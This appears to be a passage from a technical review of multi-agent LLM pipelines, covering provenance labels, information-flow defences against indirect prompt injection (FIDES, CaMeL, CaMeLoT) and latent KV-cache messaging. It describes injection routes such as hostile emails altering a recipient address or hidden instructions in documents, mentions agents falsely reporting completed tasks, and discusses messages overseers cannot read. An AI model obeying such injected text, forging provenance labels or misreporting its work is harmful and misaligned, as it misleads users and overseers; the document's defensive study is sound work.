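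The same results cast doubt on the advice to put most of the effort into the first check. The first check had already flagged at least 174 of the 179 numbers that the second check caught, but the analyst had used them anyway. Repeating the correction seems to have worked, because the share of altered figures still present fell from 70.2% in the analyst's text to 24.6% in the writer's with checks, and only from 92.2% to 65.9% without them. Singh and Pawar did not run the pipeline with only one check, so the separate effect of each is unknown.

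### The missing comparison with structured handoffs

All the messages in this pipeline were free text. Singh and Pawar state that they did not compare their checks with structured handoffs, such as typed JSON fields or citations passed along with each number. A record could keep $71.2 billion in its own field beside the 8.3% the analyst computed from it, so a program could still check the original number after the writer had finished. The copying experiments suggest that the record would also preserve the false number, so a check would be easier but still needed.

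The nearest evidence comes from *Structured State Reconciliation for Human-AI Task Handover* (2026), which compared two ways of writing handover reports from the same inputs. In one, a language model wrote the report directly from system logs and free-text notes. In the other, software first combined the inputs into typed facts with their sources, times and any conflicts, and the model wrote from those. The two kinds of report were about equally useful, but the structured method produced significantly less misinformation. The improvement may have come from resolving the conflicts as much as from the format. The study also covers only a single handover, so it does not show whether a provenance label would remain intact after passing through an analyst, a writer and a reviewer.

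## Tests of provenance labels

The next model can read a provenance label in its prompt and give the item more or less weight, or ordinary software can read the label and refuse an action that breaks a rule. If the potassium record contains `"checked": false`, a prescribing model might rely less on the value, while a program could block any change of medicine until someone repeats the test. Experiments have found little benefit from giving labels to models as advice. Software that enforces rules based on labels can stop whole classes of attack, but it also blocks a good deal of legitimate work.

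### Labels as advice to the next model

The main test of labels as advice comes from *LDP*, in which Sunil Prakash presents the LLM Delegate Protocol and compares it with A2A. Each model in LDP has an identity card with more than 20 fields, while A2A has seven. The card gives the model's name and version, its security domain, estimates of its quality, delay and cost for each skill, and a short description of how it reasons, such as "fast-practical".

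Two models then agree on one of six payload modes: plain text, typed JSON records called semantic frames, vectors, graphs, compressed model states, or slices of a KV cache. If a mode fails, the software falls back to a simpler one, and every model must support plain text. Prakash tested only text and semantic frames.

Each result also carries a provenance record, which lists the model that produced the result, a confidence score, the method behind that score, whether a check took place, and the outcome of the check. In the published example, the score of 0.84 is a self-report from the model that wrote the answer. A verified status should mean more than this score because it refers to a separate check.

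Prakash tested these labels on 15 tasks in which a model had to combine the opinions of three others. The three were small models running on one computer: Qwen3 8B, Qwen2.5-Coder 7B and Llama 3.2 3B. In the false-label condition, Prakash raised one model's confidence to 0.99 and marked its answer as verified. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored the results from 1 to 10. The table gives means and standard deviations.

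| Labels | Decision quality | Calibration | Tokens for combining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 7.65 ± 1.21 | 9.13 ± 0.83 | 970 |
| None | 7.85 ± 1.84 | 9.33 ± 0.72 | 802 |
| False | 6.85 ± 2.66 | 7.87 ± 2.90 | 1,018 |

Prakash concludes that false labels reduce quality significantly, but reports no significance test for that comparison. Treating the two groups as independent gives:

```
standard error = √(1.84²/15 + 2.66²/15) = 0.84
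gap            = 7.85 − 6.85 = 1.00, or about 1.2 standard errors
```

The 95% interval runs from a loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 0.7, so the data do not establish any harm. With this much variation, an experiment would need about 80 tasks per condition for an 80% chance of detecting a one-point gap. If all three conditions used the same 15 tasks, a paired comparison might be more sensitive, but Prakash reports only averages. The gap in calibration is more suggestive, at 1.9 standard errors. The wide spread under false labels is also consistent with the labels doing harm only on the few tasks where the overrated model was wrong.

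A second problem with the design is that the false condition changed the verification field as well as the confidence score. The combining model received a high score together with a false assurance that someone had checked the answer, so the experiment cannot separate the effects of the two. Prakash argues that confidence scores are harmful without verification, and that LDP's verification fields address this risk. But a verification field offers no protection if its contents can be false. Protection requires an actual check by someone other than the model that wrote the answer.

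Wang and colleagues' test of confidentiality provides better evidence that false labels can mislead a model. Reversing a list of permitted audiences made the model reveal the private fact in nearly every output. It is unclear whether an inflated confidence score has a similar effect. Accurate labels did not help in Prakash's test either. The score was 0.2 points lower with labels than without them, a difference well within noise, and the labels increased token use by 21%.

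### Other results from the LDP study

Semantic frames reduced the average token count by 37%, from 1,215 to 765, over 20 tasks per format (p = 0.031). A2A's JSON wrapper reduced it only to 1,128. Judged quality was 5.54 for text and 5.70 for frames, but the scores varied so much that frames could have been two points worse or better. Prakash's example request asks the model in a full sentence to classify a review and briefly justify the choice, which the frame shortens to "Classify sentiment" and "label+justification". As in Chen and colleagues' tests, the saving may come from brevity rather than from the fields.

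Easy tasks ran much faster with the identity cards because LDP sent them to the smallest model. They took 2.9 seconds on average, compared with 34.8 under A2A. The other tasks were slower, however, and the average over all 30 tasks was 85.6 seconds with LDP, 67.4 with A2A and 42.2 when the software picked a model at random. Quality scores were 6.80, 7.43 and 6.95 respectively, and these differences could easily be due to chance.

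LDP also lets the receiver store the conversation, so the sender doesn't have to repeat it. Over ten rounds, LDP used 12,990 tokens, 19% fewer than A2A's 16,010. Over three rounds, there was no difference. The 39% in the paper's abstract overstates the reduction because it is the share of A2A's tokens used for repeated context.

Prakash simulated the security and fallback tests by applying fixed rules to 100 invented attacks and 40 invented failures. In the simulations, LDP detected 96% of unauthorised requests, compared with 6% for A2A, and completed every task after a communication failure, compared with 35% for A2A. Because the rules were fixed, these results follow from the fields that each specification contains. They do not measure how either protocol would perform against a real attacker or on a failing network.

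### Labels as conditions for an action

Specialised models often read text from outside sources, such as emails and web pages. This text may contain instructions aimed at the model, which cannot reliably distinguish them from its designer's instructions because both arrive as tokens. Security researchers call such attacks *indirect prompt injection*. Prompt chaining can make them worse, because one model may copy the injected instructions into the next model's prompt.

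Training and filters make these attacks less likely to succeed but cannot guarantee that they fail. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, take a different approach, which computer scientists developed in the 1970s for ordinary programs. Software labels every item and enforces rules about where the item may go:

1. When a tool reads an item, software records whether its source is trusted and who may read it.
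2. When a program combines several items, it marks the result as untrusted if any of them was untrusted. Only people who may read all the items may read the result.
3. When a model writes something, software gives the output the combined label of everything in the prompt, because it cannot tell which parts the model used.
4. Before any action, software compares the labels with a policy. A consequential action, such as a payment, requires trusted inputs. A message may go only to people who may read everything it draws on.
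5. If the action breaks the policy, software refuses it and can tell the model, which may then find another way.

In the hospital, the labels could look like this:

| Item | Trusted? | Permitted readers |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory report | Yes | Ward team, pharmacist |
| Email from outside the hospital | No | Ward team, receptionist |
| Summary that a model writes from both | No | Ward team |

Software would block any prescription change based on the summary, because one of the summary's inputs is untrusted. It would also stop the summary from being sent to the pharmacist, who is not allowed to read the email. Both restrictions would apply even if the model treated the email as entirely credible. *From Agent Traces to Trust* says the danger can come from "influence, not content alone".

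### Keeping untrusted text out of the planner's prompt

Applying these rules strictly soon brings an agent to a halt, because once the planning model has read one outside email, everything it writes is untrusted and software must refuse every consequential action that follows. CaMeL (Google DeepMind, 2025) and FIDES (Microsoft, 2025) avoid this by keeping the email out of the planner's prompt. Both build on the programmer Simon Willison's 2023 proposal to have one model plan and a second, *quarantined* model with no tools read the untrusted text.

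In CaMeL, the planner reads only the user's request and writes the whole plan in advance as a short program. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three steps: read the messages in a channel, have the quarantined model find Bob's email address in them, and send Bob a message about a meeting. An interpreter runs the plan and labels each value with its sources and permitted readers. A malicious message in the channel cannot add a step, because the plan already exists. It can only change the address, which the interpreter has labelled as coming from untrusted text. A policy that requires a trusted recipient then stops the meeting message from being sent.

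That policy would also block the message if the address were correct. The label records where the address came from, and a genuine address from an untrusted channel has the same label as a false one.

FIDES, built by Costa and colleagues, lets the planner decide each step as it goes. When a tool returns untrusted data, software stores it in a variable and gives the planner only the variable's name. The planner can then forward three emails to a colleague without reading them, or have the quarantined model summarise them into another variable. In both systems, the quarantined model's output goes to software rather than to the planner, the reverse of prompt chaining.

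Some tasks require the planner to act on information in the text, such as adding a calendar entry whenever an email requests a meeting. FIDES can restrict the quarantined model to a yes-or-no answer and include the type of the answer in its label. A single bit cannot carry a hidden instruction, so a policy may let the planner act on it. However, an email could still make the quarantined model answer "yes" when there is no request, and a wrong answer about whether a patient has an allergy could do serious harm. Costa and colleagues left these restricted answers out of their benchmark tests, so the results below do not cover them.

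FIDES comes with a proof of *explicit secrecy*, which means that if the labels are right, no tool call directly copies secret data to a place where an outsider could read it. The proof does not cover what an outsider can infer from the agent's choice of actions. For example, if the agent creates a calendar entry only when a private email asks for one, anyone who can see the calendar learns something about the email. Preventing this would mean banning almost every visible action after the agent reads anything private.

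### What the protection costs

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES with GPT-4o on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 everyday tasks in simulated office, travel, banking and Slack accounts. They measured task completion without attacks, then paired the tasks with hidden instructions and counted how often the attacker achieved their goal.

| Planner | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack | Successful attacks |
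|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary planner | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% | 152 |
| Ordinary planner with policy checks | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% | 0 |
| FIDES without policy checks | 63.5% | 50.0% | 65.0% | 63.8% | 21 |
| FIDES with policy checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% | 0 |

In the paper's main comparison, between the two planners with checks, FIDES completes 8 percentage points more of the tasks on average. A designer deciding whether to adopt such a system would want to compare it with the ordinary planner, which completes 84% of the tasks on average, while the system completes 50%.

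Refusals caused less than half of that fall. FIDES without checks averaged only 61%, largely because GPT-4o often confused variable names or failed to consult the quarantined model. Adding the checks lowered the average by about 11 more points. With OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES without checks was only 6.3 points behind the ordinary planner. Current models are much stronger than either, so they probably lose little through mishandled variables, and refusals should account for most of the remaining loss.

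Better models cannot remove that part. Many banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, such as paying the bill it describes. The software cannot distinguish a legitimate bill in an untrusted file from a fraudulent one, so it blocks both.

The zeros in the last column mean that no attack broke the policy. AgentDojo's own scoring counted three successful attacks against FIDES with checks, but Costa and colleagues removed them after inspecting each case. Across the protected planners, some removed cases were actions that the policy allowed, such as harmless Slack messages, and others changed the wording of a text without changing what the agent did. An email that made the quarantined model write an empty summary would not count as a successful attack.

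The labels also had the advantage of advance knowledge of the attacks. Costa and colleagues marked a data field as untrusted if at least one attack in the benchmark used it. A hospital would not have a list of future attacks, so it would have to decide for itself which fields outsiders can influence.

CaMeL showed a similar drawback in a more recent test. Nikolaou and colleagues ran it with Claude Haiku 4.5 on the same 97 tasks without attacks, so every task was legitimate. It completed 49 tasks, refused 26 and carried out a faulty plan in 22.

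The labels' contribution to security is harder to determine. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) compared CaMeL with a newer system, ELBA, on AgentDojo's Slack tasks. Both resisted all 105 attacks even with policy enforcement switched off, so separating the planner from untrusted text was apparently enough. Labels are needed against attacks that keep the plan's steps but change a value, such as Bob's address, and the test could not measure that benefit. ELBA also uses labels to relax the separation. Its quarantined model may call tools, but software restricts which ones after the model has read something untrusted.

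### Rules about the order of steps

CaMeL checks each action just before it happens, which makes some rules about the order of steps hard to express. For example, a hospital might require a repeat potassium test before any change of medicine. CaMeLoT, an extension by Nikolaou and colleagues, examines the whole plan before anything runs. It converts the plan into a finite set of states and uses a model checker, a program that explores every path through them. If a path breaks a rule, CaMeLoT describes it to the planner, which can then repair the plan.

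Nikolaou and colleagues wrote seven unsafe plans for a computer-security team, including one that disconnected a machine without approval. CaMeLoT caught all seven, and a simplified version of CaMeL caught one. The researchers deliberately chose rules that CaMeL cannot easily express, so the result illustrates that kind of rule but is weak evidence of how often such errors occur. CaMeLoT cannot check permitted readers before a plan runs, because the list of people with access to a file may not be available until then. CaMeLoT reproduced 22 of CaMeL's 28 rules about trusted sources and left the other six to CaMeL.

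### Labels that spread too far

Since a result takes on the strictest label among its inputs, strict labels spread as work proceeds, and software has to refuse more and more actions. *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Gregory, Domico and colleagues, 2026) studies how this *label creep* depends on the layout of a team. In its simulation, which used no language models, five agents shared tasks of 20 tool calls. Each agent remembered everything it had seen and kept the strictest label it had met. The paper measures loss as the share of tool calls that carried a "sensitive" label.

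In a star layout, every message passes through a central coordinator, which picks up the label of each message it forwards and passes it on with later ones. When four of the 20 calls introduced sensitive data, the star had about five percentage points more sensitive calls than the ideal layout for the task. A ring had about three points more, and a full mesh, in which every agent can message every other, had no more than the ideal. Keeping the sensitive tools with a few agents also helped. The mesh avoids the coordinator's accumulation of labels, but software has more connections to monitor, 10 for five agents and 190 for twenty.

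This result suggests a precaution for the many pipelines that have a supervisor at the centre. The supervisor can forward a reference to a sensitive record, so that only the specialist that needs the record opens it. Still, no layout removed label creep entirely, because some steps depend on sensitive data.

Another way to limit the spread is to find out which inputs affected an output. Costa and colleagues describe an earlier method that picks out the influential messages and has the model answer again from those alone. Because the final prompt contains only those messages, a narrower label is easy to justify. *Sightline* (2026) instead estimates which inputs flow into each tool call and removes the labels of the rest. On AgentDojo, it removed more unnecessary labels than seven other methods, the best of which removed 38.3%, and it let no attack through. The rule is still strict, but it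 now depends on an estimate that can be wrong, and *Sightline* kept the labels of almost all the attack text rather than all of it.

### Marking forecasts and undoing them

The labels in *VST* distinguish forecasts from facts. The system searches for formulas that predict share prices. Two "miner" agents propose formulas and ways of scoring them, six evaluators criticise the proposals, and a report agent turns the criticism into advice for the next cycle. To save time, a predictor based on gpt-oss-120b forecasts the advice several cycles ahead, and the miners work from the forecast.

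Every message has an envelope, a body and a provenance block. The provenance block marks the message as observed or speculative and records whether the system has committed it to the permanent record. Work based on a forecast stays in a separate area until it passes four checks, which cover the form of the forecast, the consistency of the miners' output, the evaluators' criticism, and performance on development data. If it fails any check, the software rolls back to the last committed state. The software also blocks forecasts from reaching the evaluators, which might otherwise judge the miners' work by how well it matched the forecast.

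In one run of 1,646 rounds, the system committed 1,308 forecasts and rolled back 33. In most of the other rounds, no forecast was reliable enough to try. The evaluators' criticism triggered six of the rollbacks, and performance on the development data triggered 27. The checks on form and consistency triggered none, so the typed format did not catch any bad forecasts. By the paper's count, the commits skipped about 1,924 cycles, but there was no comparison run to show whether the system finished sooner.

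A second run gave the predictor the same information as free text. In both runs, 97.5% of the tested forecasts passed. The formulas from the free-text run were, if anything, somewhat better. The top 100 formulas from each run were chosen on development data. On later data, their median Sharpe ratio (return relative to risk) was 0.86 for free text and 0.27 for typed records. With only one run per format, the gap may be due to chance, but these results give no evidence that typed records improve performance.

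*VST* therefore defends typed messages on grounds of safety and auditing. Its claim that free text cannot support a check on where forecasts go is too strong. The check reads the envelope and the provenance block, and the report agent's advice in *VST* is already an ordinary string inside the body. A designer could put the same labels around a paragraph of prose and get the same protection.

Replay reconstructs what happened from the log rather than rerunning the language models, which could give different answers. Rollback restores only the application's own stores and would not recover from a crash halfway through a commit. The safety properties follow from the design, but nobody has tested them, for example by trying to send a forecast to an evaluator.

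### Who writes the label

None of the enforcing systems lets its models control the labels. CaMeL's interpreter attaches the sources, and VST's software generates the identifiers. If a model rewrote the whole potassium record each time it passed it on, it could drop the provenance block or change `"checked": false` to true, and constrained decoding would accept either value. Software should therefore attach the sender, the time and the source, and the program or person that carries out a check should record its result. Only the confidence field has to come from the model, and a policy should treat it as a claim.

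A source label can be accurate without showing which source influenced a model's output. If a model writes a recommendation after reading a laboratory report and an email, software can record that both were in the prompt, but not which of them led to the recommendation. *Agent libOS* (2026), which describes a system for running agents, states that the system's provenance links record how items are connected, not whether one caused another. The system also never treats the record as permission to act.

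### What a signature proves

A digital signature lets the receiver detect later changes to a label. The sender's software computes the signature from the exact message and a secret key, and the receiver checks it with a matching public key. If anyone alters a single character, the check fails. A valid signature therefore shows that the holder of the secret key signed this exact message.

A message can have a valid signature and still be false. If the laboratory model misreads 6.1 as 6.7 and signs the result, the signature is valid. LDP's design includes a signature on every message, and a signature on the false score of 0.99 would also have been valid.

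Signatures also stop being useful when a relay rewrites what it receives. If the laboratory signs its report and a relay shortens it to "potassium is high", the laboratory's signature no longer matches the text. The relay can sign its own sentence, but that only proves the relay wrote it. For the recipient to check what the laboratory reported, the pipeline has to carry the original signed report, or a way to find it, alongside the summary.

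Signatures can still reduce unnecessary refusals. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) suggests that signed documentation, or a code change from an authenticated maintainer, might justify a less restrictive label. The designer would then rely on the maintainer's judgement as well as the signature, since a maintainer can sign text copied from elsewhere.

### Reopening the source

A source identifier is often more useful than a confidence score, because a later stage can use it to open the original record. *LLM Agents for Interactive Workflow Provenance* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) shows such a record from a chemistry workflow at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. The record contains the task and workflow identifiers, the inputs and outputs, the start and end times, and the machine that ran the task. One output is the energy of a carbon–hydrogen bond, recorded as 98.65 without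 a unit. Someone who doubts the number can use the task identifier to find the molecular fragments and starting energy behind it, then repeat the calculation.

The records go into a database that later stages can search while the workflow is still running. A large workflow produces too many records to fit in a prompt, so Souza and colleagues give the model a summary of the available fields, which it uses to write a database query.

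Suppose three relays have reduced the hospital laboratory's message to "potassium high, review medicines", with the identifier `lab-report-88213` still attached. The message has lost the value, the time and the warning about the late sample, but a program can open report 88213 to recover all three and check for a repeat test since then. This is consistent with the data processing inequality because the program gets the information from the report, not the message. Ao and colleagues showed the benefit in a small test, where reviewers were correct in all eight cases when they could open the records and in five when they had only the reports.

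This works only if the identifier arrives intact. If a model miscopies it as 88231, the lookup may fail, which at least reveals the error, or may open another patient's report. The program should check that the patient number in the report matches the one in the message. The later stage also needs permission to read the report. If the hospital withholds that permission for privacy, the prescribing model has only the summary, and a program or person with access has to make the comparison.

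## Experiments with messages people cannot read

Source identifiers and checked values are useful because people and programs can read them. Some researchers want models to exchange their internal states instead of text, because writing takes time and discards much of what the sender computed. Their experiments show large time savings, but the evidence on accuracy is mixed. Reviewers also cannot read these messages, because they contain only numbers.

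### The case against text

In *Why do AI agents communicate in human language?*, Zhou, Feng and colleagues (2025) argue that text is a poor medium for communication between models because many different internal states can produce the same sentence. The receiver therefore cannot recover the sender's state from the text, and the error grows with each exchange. They add that training a model to predict the next token doesn't teach it to keep to a role or track what other models are doing.

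The inference from lost information to worse results is weak, because a receiver needs the facts that matter for its own task and rarely the sender's whole state. Text can deliver such facts almost intact. Zeng's strong relay still had at least 97% of the original facts after six hops, whatever the format. Some of the failures Zhou and colleagues cite, such as agents reporting that they finished a task they never carried out, also have little to do with the medium.

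Speed is a better argument for messages people cannot read. *Cache-to-Cache* (Fu, Min and colleagues, 2025) timed two small models answering multiple-choice questions together. A text handoff took 1.6 seconds per question, of which the sender spent 1.3 seconds writing an 80-token message. Passing internal states instead took 0.45 seconds.

Zhou and colleagues concede that text helps people read, debug and intervene in a pipeline. Liu's survey adds that text works between organisations, since any vendor's model can read it. Passing internal states requires access to both models' internals, so the experiments below all use models with public weights. Most of these models have 0.5 to 14 billion parameters and are far weaker than the best current systems.

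### How a KV-cache handoff works

Suppose the laboratory model and the prescribing model are two copies of the same language model with different instructions. Jin, Kuang and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Primitives*, set out the handoff in a form that would work as follows:

1. The laboratory model processes its instructions and the report, which fills its cache.
2. The prescribing model processes its own instructions and fills its own cache.
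3. At each layer, software appends the laboratory model's keys and values to the prescribing model's.
4. Software adjusts the positions of the added entries, so that the two caches form one continuous sequence.
5. The prescribing model generates its output from the joined cache.

For each layer, the calculation is:

```
K = [K_receiver ; K_sender]
V = [V_receiver ; V_sender]
output = softmax(q Kᵀ / √d) V
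```

The semicolon means "followed by", q is the query computed for the token the receiver is processing, and d is the length of a key. The softmax turns the match between the query and each key into a weight, and the output is the weighted sum of the values. The receiver therefore uses the sender's entries just as it uses its own.

The fourth step is necessary because many models mark a token's position by rotating its key through an angle that grows with the position. If the prescribing model's instructions take 200 tokens and the laboratory model processed 40 tokens, the laboratory model's entries move from positions 1–40 to 201–240. Software therefore rotates each of their keys by the angle that corresponds to 200 positions.

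The message covers everything the sender processed, including its instructions, so sending it is like forwarding the whole conversation as numbers. It is also large. Rossi, Raghunath and colleagues (2026), in *Receiver-Conditioned Latent Communication Gives 94% CacheBack*, put the cache of Qwen3 8B at 144 kilobytes per token, so the 40 tokens above would take almost 6 megabytes.

When both models are identical, forwarding the cache should have nearly the same effect as pasting in the text it was computed from, because the receiver would compute much the same keys and values from that text. Jin and colleagues rely on this equivalence, but two of their tests with Qwen3-8B found large differences between text and cache. In one, they inserted sentences from unrelated problems into a worked mathematics solution and asked the model to continue. With ten such sentences, the model solved 47% of the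 problems when given the text and 93% when given the cache. In the other, they hid an extra instruction halfway through a long document. The model followed it 16% of the time with the text and 73% with the cache.

These gaps are hard to reconcile with the equivalence, so the two conditions probably differed in something besides the medium, such as how the prompt presented the text. Jin and colleagues count the higher rate of following the hidden instruction as robustness, but it would be a weakness if the instruction came from an outside email.

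### Translating between different models

Two different models cannot join their caches directly. Training shapes a model's queries and keys together, so one model's queries do not match another's keys. The models may also divide text into different tokens and have different numbers of layers.

Fu and colleagues train a small network, called a fuser, to translate. Both models read the same question. Software matches up their tokens, then pairs their layers, starting from the last. At each layer, the fuser combines the two caches and adds the result to the receiver's own:

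```
new cache = receiver's cache + F(receiver's cache, sender's cache)
```

A learned switch at each layer determines whether to add anything. Keeping the receiver's cache was essential. When Fu and colleagues replaced it with a translation of the sender's cache, average accuracy on four multiple-choice tests was 20.7%, worse than guessing among four answers.

The full method beat text by an average of 3.1 to 5.4 percentage points with three different senders, and was 1.5 to 14.4 times as fast. The largest speed-up came with a sender that had not been trained to follow instructions and wrote very long messages. The receiver was always Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model.

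Fu and colleagues also ran comparisons that help to explain the gain. The averages below cover the same four tests.

| Arrangement | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Receiver alone | 37.0% |
| Receiver alone, after further training | 41.5% |
| Text from Qwen2.5-0.5B | 42.6% |
| Translated cache from a second copy of the receiver | 46.4% |
| Translated cache from Qwen2.5-0.5B | 48.0% |

The translated cache added 11 points to the receiver's own score, but more than 9 of them remained when a copy of the receiver replaced the other model. The different model's knowledge therefore accounts for only about 1.5 points. The comparison with text is also uneven, because the fuser was trained on 500,000 examples and the text handoff had no training.

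Each new pair of models needs its own fuser, and Fu and colleagues describe scaling to many models as an open problem. A pipeline that often changes its models would have to keep training new fusers, which text messages don't require.

### LatentMAS and its text baseline

Zou, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems*, introduced LatentMAS, in which models reason as well as communicate without words. A model normally turns its last hidden state into a token, which becomes its next input. LatentMAS instead multiplies the hidden state by a fixed matrix that gives it roughly the form of an input token, then feeds it back to the model. After up to 80 such steps, the model passes its cache to the next model, and only the last model writes text. The models must be identical, but they need no further training.

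Zou and colleagues compared LatentMAS with a single model and with the same team exchanging text. The table shows results for Qwen3-14B in a chain of planner, critic, refiner and solver. Each cell gives accuracy, output tokens and time per run.

| Test | Single model | Text chain | LatentMAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 83.7% / 1,118 / 536 s | 93.8% / 3,324 / 3,729 s | 95.2% / 644 / 1,952 s |
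| MedQA (medical exams) | 64.7% / 1,746 / 1,360 s | 80.3% / 3,444 / 4,142 s | 80.7% / 1,841 / 1,420 s |
| HumanEval+ (programming) | 76.8% / 2,366 / 1,084 s | 81.1% / 5,934 / 4,062 s | 86.5% / 2,042 / 1,285 s |

LatentMAS was about four times as fast as text on average and produced 71 to 84% fewer output tokens, depending on how Zou and colleagues arranged the team. It was still slower than a single model in most tests.

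The headline accuracy gain of up to 14.6% is over a single model. Zou and colleagues report average gains over text of 2.8% for the chain and 4.6% for a team of experts with a summariser, but the differences in their tables for the Qwen3 models average only 1.5 and 0.8 percentage points, respectively.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) later found the opposite in *Task-Oriented Key-Layer KV Communication for Efficient Latent Multi-Agent Collaboration*, which compared LatentMAS with a text chain on seven tests with three models. Text scored higher in 18 of the 21 combinations and tied in two. Both papers reported 80.5% for LatentMAS with Qwen3-8B on HumanEval+, but the text chain scored 80.5% in the earlier paper and 89.6% in the later one. This nine-point gap between the two text baselines is larger than any lead over text that Zou and colleagues reported. LatentMAS was still faster in most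 of these tests, so the evidence that it is faster than text is much stronger than the evidence that it is more accurate.

### Replacing the cache with the wrong one

As *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?* warns, even a real gain in accuracy may not come from the content of the message. Cheng, Das and Ramnath (2026), in *When Does Latent Communication Pay?*, tested this thoroughly. They ran LatentMAS unchanged up to the handoff and then replaced the cache with one of the following:

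- the cache from a different question;
- a cache of the same size filled with zeros;
- random numbers with the same average and spread as the real cache at each layer;
- in one set of tests, the cache of a sender that had read irrelevant facts in the same format.

The cache from a different question is the most informative replacement. Across a batch, the receiver gets the same caches as before but matched to the wrong questions, so any fall in accuracy must come from the mismatch.

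Cheng and colleagues used the replacements in two situations. In the first, only the sender saw the necessary facts, which were four invented statements, each linking one random seven-letter word to another. The receiver had to say which of four words was linked to a given word. In the second, the receiver had an ordinary test question in its prompt and could answer it alone. The table shows results for Qwen3-8B.

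| Cache delivered | Private facts | GSM8K | MedQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| The right one | 100% | 93.7% | 75.2% |
| From a different question | 11% | 93.7% | 74.8% |
| From a sender with irrelevant facts | 24% | – | – |
| Zeros | 2% | Little change | 60.5% |
| Random numbers | – | Under 1% | 0% |

When the sender had private facts, the cache delivered them to the receiver. The receiver answered all 1,500 questions correctly with the right cache and guessed with an irrelevant one. With another example's cache, it did worse than guessing because it gave the answer that fitted that example's facts about 64% of the time. The pattern was the same with four other models and in a version that put the facts in short paragraphs.

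Qwen3-8B answered every question correctly whether it received the private facts through the cache or as text in its prompt. Mistral-Nemo-12B did better with text, scoring nearly 100% compared with about 85% through the cache. Cheng and colleagues included the text condition only to confirm that the task was solvable, and they draw no general conclusion about caches versus text.

On the ordinary tests, the solver scored almost the same with the right cache as with the wrong one, so it gained little from what the planner, critic and refiner had worked out about the question. Across seven combinations of test and Qwen3 model, the largest difference was 1.5 points and the others were all below half a point. Cheng and colleagues had decided in advance to treat differences within 2.8 points as equivalent, because that was the average gain Zou and colleagues reported. That limit is wide for gains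 that average about 1.5 points in the tables. The individual estimates are more precise, but they are still consistent with a contribution of a point or two.

On MedQA, filling the cache with zeros lowered the score by 14.7 points, but only 0.4 of those points depended on having the cache for the right question. A test that used only zeros could therefore exaggerate how much the message mattered. Zeroing the cache also differs from removing it, since a key of zeros still receives some of the receiver's attention and the zero value paired with it adds nothing. None of the replacements removed the cache altogether, so the experiment doesn't show whether a well-formed but irrelevant cache helps the receiver or a zeroed one harms it.

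Cheng and colleagues then repeated the private-facts test on two other systems. With KVComm, which sends the caches of selected layers, the receiver answered 32% of questions correctly with the right cache and 23% with the wrong one, so some of the content arrived. With Cache-to-Cache, it answered 23% correctly with either cache. Cache-to-Cache's benchmark gains may still be real, because Fu and colleagues trained its fuser to combine two readings of the same question, whereas this test required it to deliver facts the receiver had never seen.

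A cache handoff can therefore be useful when the sender has private evidence, which is also the theory's condition for any useful message between models. Brito and Baquero (2026), in *When Latent Agents Lie*, tested this on 65 questions from HiddenBench, a benchmark of hidden-profile problems. With Qwen3-4B, a coordinator that received the specialists' caches answered 22 correctly, compared with 15 when the specialists sent text. Removing one essential specialist's cache changed 10 of 21 correct answers to wrong ones.

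A lead of seven questions is small but plausible, because a cache includes the private facts that a specialist might omit. Pasting each specialist's evidence into the coordinator's prompt would have the same advantage.

### Sending part of the cache

Sending full caches becomes impractical when the sources are long. Rossi and colleagues gave each of three models at least 40,000 tokens of Wikipedia articles, and a fourth model had to combine the material. The full caches would take about 16 gigabytes with Qwen3 8B, and on every task they left the receiver too little room to answer. Splitting the reading among several models had no benefit because the receiver still got all of it.

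Zhang and colleagues shrink the message by sending only one layer of the cache. Their method, KITE, first runs the receiver with the full cache, then repeats the run with each layer's cache alone. It keeps the layer that brings the receiver's hidden states closest to those from the full run. Qwen3-8B has 36 layers, so the message is 36 times smaller than the full cache.

KITE was also more accurate than LatentMAS in every test. The largest gain was 23.3 percentage points, or seven of thirty competition problems. KITE did less well against text, and with Qwen3-8B the text chain was more accurate on six of seven tests.

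One layer beats the full cache, which is odd because KITE chooses the layer that best imitates the full cache. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the other layers add redundant or conflicting information. Another possibility, based on the findings of Cheng and colleagues, is that a smaller message may disturb the receiver less if the receiver could solve these problems alone. The main comparison cannot separate the two explanations because it includes neither a single model nor a mismatched cache.

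KITE's figures also exaggerate the size of text messages. Zhang and colleagues count each token as the list of 4,096 numbers that represents it inside the model. On easy science questions with Qwen3-8B, that makes the text 7.1 million numbers and the KITE message 2.8 million. Software can send the same text as about 1,700 numbers, one for each token.

Rossi and colleagues select by position instead, using a question from the receiver. The sender reads its articles, and software then appends the question. The selector, CacheBack, measures how strongly the question's tokens attend to each earlier position and keeps the highest-scoring positions. It gives extra weight to a position that strongly matches one part of the question, because a simple average would hide that match.

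On 50 questions with Qwen3 8B, CacheBack sent a quarter of the positions. The receiver gave complete answers to 55.3% of the questions, compared with 40.7% when the senders wrote text reports, and the median time fell from 612 to 192 seconds. The pipeline was answering all 50 questions at once, so slow writing also delayed other tasks.

When CacheBack sent one position in sixteen, accuracy was 46% with the receiver's real question and 23% with an unrelated one. Using the real question is the language-model version of sending the query first in Chu and Shen's manuals. The difference in accuracy is also good evidence that the content of the message affected the answer.

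The senders that wrote text had the same question, but they summarised their articles. CacheBack copied selected parts, so the comparison is partly between copying and summarising. It favours copying, but a pipeline can also copy in text by sending excerpts.

### What a reviewer can learn from each form

Prose, records and internal states differ greatly in how far they are readable, checkable and faithful.

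| | Prose | Record | Internal state |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a reviewer can read | Everything in the message | Every field, with some knowledge of the schema | Nothing directly |
| What a program can check | Values it can find in the wording | Each field, against a rule or the source | Who sent the numbers and whether they changed |
| What remains unknown about the sender's reasoning | Whether the stated reasons are the real ones | The reasons, if no field asks for them | What the numbers mean |

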